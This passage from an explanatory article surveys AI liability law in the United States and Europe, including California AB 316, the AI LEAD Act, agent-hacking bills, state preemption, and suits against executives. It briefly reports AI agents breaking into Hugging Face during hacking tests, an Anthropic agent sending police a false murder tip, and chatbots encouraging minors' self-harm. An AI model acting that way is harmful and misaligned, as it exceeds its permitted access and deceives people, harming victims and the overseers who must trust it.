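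California has barred a similar defence by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system, so neither a developer nor a pharmacy could avoid liability by showing that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's labour federation supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

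The new law doesn't make anyone strictly liable, so the patient would still have to prove that the developer was careless or its product defective. California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which contains the rule, also lets defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban may matter most in front of a jury, since about a third of the mock jurors in Nguyen and Xu's experiment put some of the fault on the AI.

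### A federal product law for AI

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a claimant could win against a developer by proving that her harm resulted from any of the following:

- carelessness in the product's design;
- carelessness in its instructions or warnings;
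- a broken promise about the product;
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

The bill helps with the many-hands problem by defining "design" to include the choice of training data, training, fine-tuning and testing. The patient could therefore challenge the lost drug tables, the raters' preference for short answers and the four days of medical testing as parts of one bad design. A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to propose a reasonable alternative, but a court could instead infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, much as the court in *Escola* inferred negligence from a broken bottle.

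The bill is much more lenient toward deployers. A pharmacy would be liable only if it intentionally misused the model or changed it substantially in a way that the developer had not authorized or reasonably anticipated. Switching off an optional filter is probably neither. As long as the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would have to dismiss the pharmacy from the case at its request. The developer would then bear the whole loss, which would give it a strong reason to restore the drug tables but leave the pharmacy with hardly any reason to repair its filter.

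That changes if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, because the pharmacy would then have to pay in its place. This is one of the bill's better ideas. A pharmacy that builds on a cheap model from a start-up with no assets would take on the start-up's liability, so it would have a reason to choose a supplier that can pay or has insurance.

Durbin argues in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, that letting victims sue will force companies to design for safety. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary adds that the bill leaves companies free to innovate because it doesn't prescribe particular steps. The bill's endorsers include Fairplay for Kids, a children's advocacy group, and the American Association for Justice, whose trial lawyer members would gain from more lawsuits.

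The bill went to the Judiciary Committee when Durbin and Hawley introduced it. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Two answers to hacking agents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which has led to suits against OpenAI, also produced a second group of proposals. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to prove when an agent acts without instructions. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Weil fears an agent could do something criminal by human standards while "no one could be liable under current law". *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. Kahn describes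 how one of Anthropic's own internal agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, an incident the company disclosed only months later.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the hacking law with their AI Agent Accountability Act. The fullest account of the bill is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Someone who operates an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Just before the plan's release, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described it as liability for "reckless" design. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known danger, whereas a developer that "should have known" may just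 have been careless, and American criminal law usually requires more than ordinary carelessness.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has proposed the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports. The bill would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It is still a discussion draft, which Trahan released on October 7, 2026.

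The two proposals would work very differently in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the parties would argue about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and a court would have to study the repairs, the missing monitor and the decision to restart the tests, whereas most of that would be irrelevant under Trahan's draft.

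The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Weil wants something close to this but doesn't think current law achieves it. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, thinks state tort law is flexible enough to hold AI companies accountable in many cases, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

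Most Republicans at the hearing were more worried about China. Joni Ernst argued that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. Liability would cost American developers money, but a rule for products sold in the United States can apply to Chinese companies too, and the AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers to register a US agent. Ernst's argument would be stronger against a rule like Trahan's if that rule covered tests inside American laboratories, because a Chinese laboratory running the same tests would not have to pay.

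The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability only for disasters. The campaign group's model bill would apply when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when a few laboratories hold the evidence. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to small companies that can't test or fix the model. The bill would void such contracts and exempt deployers.

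That would put the loss on the companies best able to prevent it. But a developer may be unable to pay for a disaster of this size, so the bill would work much better with compulsory insurance. The thresholds would also exclude most of the near misses that Weil wants courts to penalize.

### Who decides, Congress or the states?

States are acting before Congress does. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would allow product liability claims against chatbot providers and make them strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. If it passes, claimants in New Jersey won't have to argue over whether *Rodgers* excludes chatbots. The bill's supporters say they based it on a model by three advocacy groups, including EPIC itself, which campaigns for privacy. A committee approved the bill on October 19, 2026, and sent it to the Assembly's appropriations committee.

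Federal politicians may override some of these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, though Congress can. Supporters of a single national standard argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. Murphy and another Democratic senator, Brian Schatz, have introduced a bill to reverse the order. In a statement from Murphy's office, Schatz argues that states should not be penalized for protecting people while Congress works out its own rules.

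Trahan has supported a limited override of state law. In June 2026 she and a Republican colleague released a draft bill that would stop states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. She said the draft would create accountability "without smothering American innovation", Roll Call (2026) reported. Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and override some state rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) warns that the bill's exceptions may leave too much state law in place to create a single set of rules.

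How much a federal override of state law affects liability depends on its wording. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so it would be odd to describe it as targeting AI development. An override is more likely to reach California's ban on blaming the AI, because that ban names companies that develop AI systems. If Congress removed state rules without creating a federal right to sue, injured people could lose claims.

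After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports. He accepts the principle even though OpenAI would be one of the first companies covered. Whether such a rule would cost OpenAI more than existing law depends on whether claimants must prove fault, whether damages are capped and whether the framework replaces state claims.

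OpenAI's written proposals focus on regulation. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. These duties could also help claimants, because American courts often treat breaking a safety statute as evidence or proof of negligence.

### Fault or no fault?

| Law, ruling or proposal | Who pays | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Status on December 5, 2026 |
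|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including makers of components; sometimes importers and sellers | Defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions | Applies to products marketed from December 9 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Whoever was at fault under national law | Fault; courts could sometimes presume causation | Withdrawn in 2025; Parliament split over reviving it |
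| Frankfurt ruling on Google's AI summaries | Nobody; the doctors wanted an order | A false summary that broke competition law | Court refused the order in September 2025 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The company, its founders and Google, if found liable | Defect or carelessness, and causation | Settled after a preliminary ruling for Garcia |
| California AB 316 | Whoever was already liable | The same as before, but the AI's autonomy is no defence | In force since January 2026 |
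| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers in some cases | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Developers: no reasonable safeguards against hacking they should have foreseen; operators: knowledge | Senate proposal; not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | Harm by the agent, even if the developer took care | Discussion draft |
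| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot providers | A product liability claim, without carelessness | In committee in the state Assembly |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of frontier models | That the model caused catastrophic harm | Model text for legislators |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Breach of a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft |
| Altman's framework | Companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks | Unclear | An idea only |

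Lawmakers tend to choose no-fault rules for products that hurt consumers and fault rules for most other harms. The Hawley–Murphy bill applies a test of reasonable safeguards, and Colorado's new law divides liability by relative fault. Lawmakers make this distinction partly out of habit, since for decades consumers have been able to sue manufacturers without proving carelessness.

Even the no-fault product rules require a defect, which can be nearly as hard to prove as carelessness. The European presumptions reduce this difficulty more than anything in force in the United States. Only the CLAIM Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill would treat developers roughly as courts treat companies that use explosives, and neither is close to becoming law.

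### Can any of these reach a person?

Nearly all of these measures target companies. An engineer isn't the manufacturer of her employer's product under the European directive, so a patient can't use the directive to sue her. The AI LEAD Act is less clear, because it defines a developer as a "person" who, among other things, "codes" an AI system, and a person can be an individual. Taken literally, that includes the engineer who wrote the data filter. A court would probably take "developer" to mean the company, since the bill's sponsors talk only about companies, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by excluding employees.

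Claimants already sue individuals under ordinary tort law. Garcia sued Character.AI's two founders as well as the company, but the case settled before a court decided whether they were liable. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, Altman and some unnamed employees. Florida's suit also names Altman.

Some senators want to go further and impose criminal penalties. In April 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would apply them to companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. Murphy has said that executives responsible for harmful agents could go to prison under the AI Agent Accountability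 Act.

The threat of prison could influence the person who decides whether dangerous tests restart. The "should have known" standard would also give her less reason to avoid hearing bad news. But it could equally apply to an on-call engineer who made a poor judgement with incomplete information, and who might then put less in writing. Murphy could reduce that risk by limiting personal liability to executives who had the authority to keep the tests switched off.
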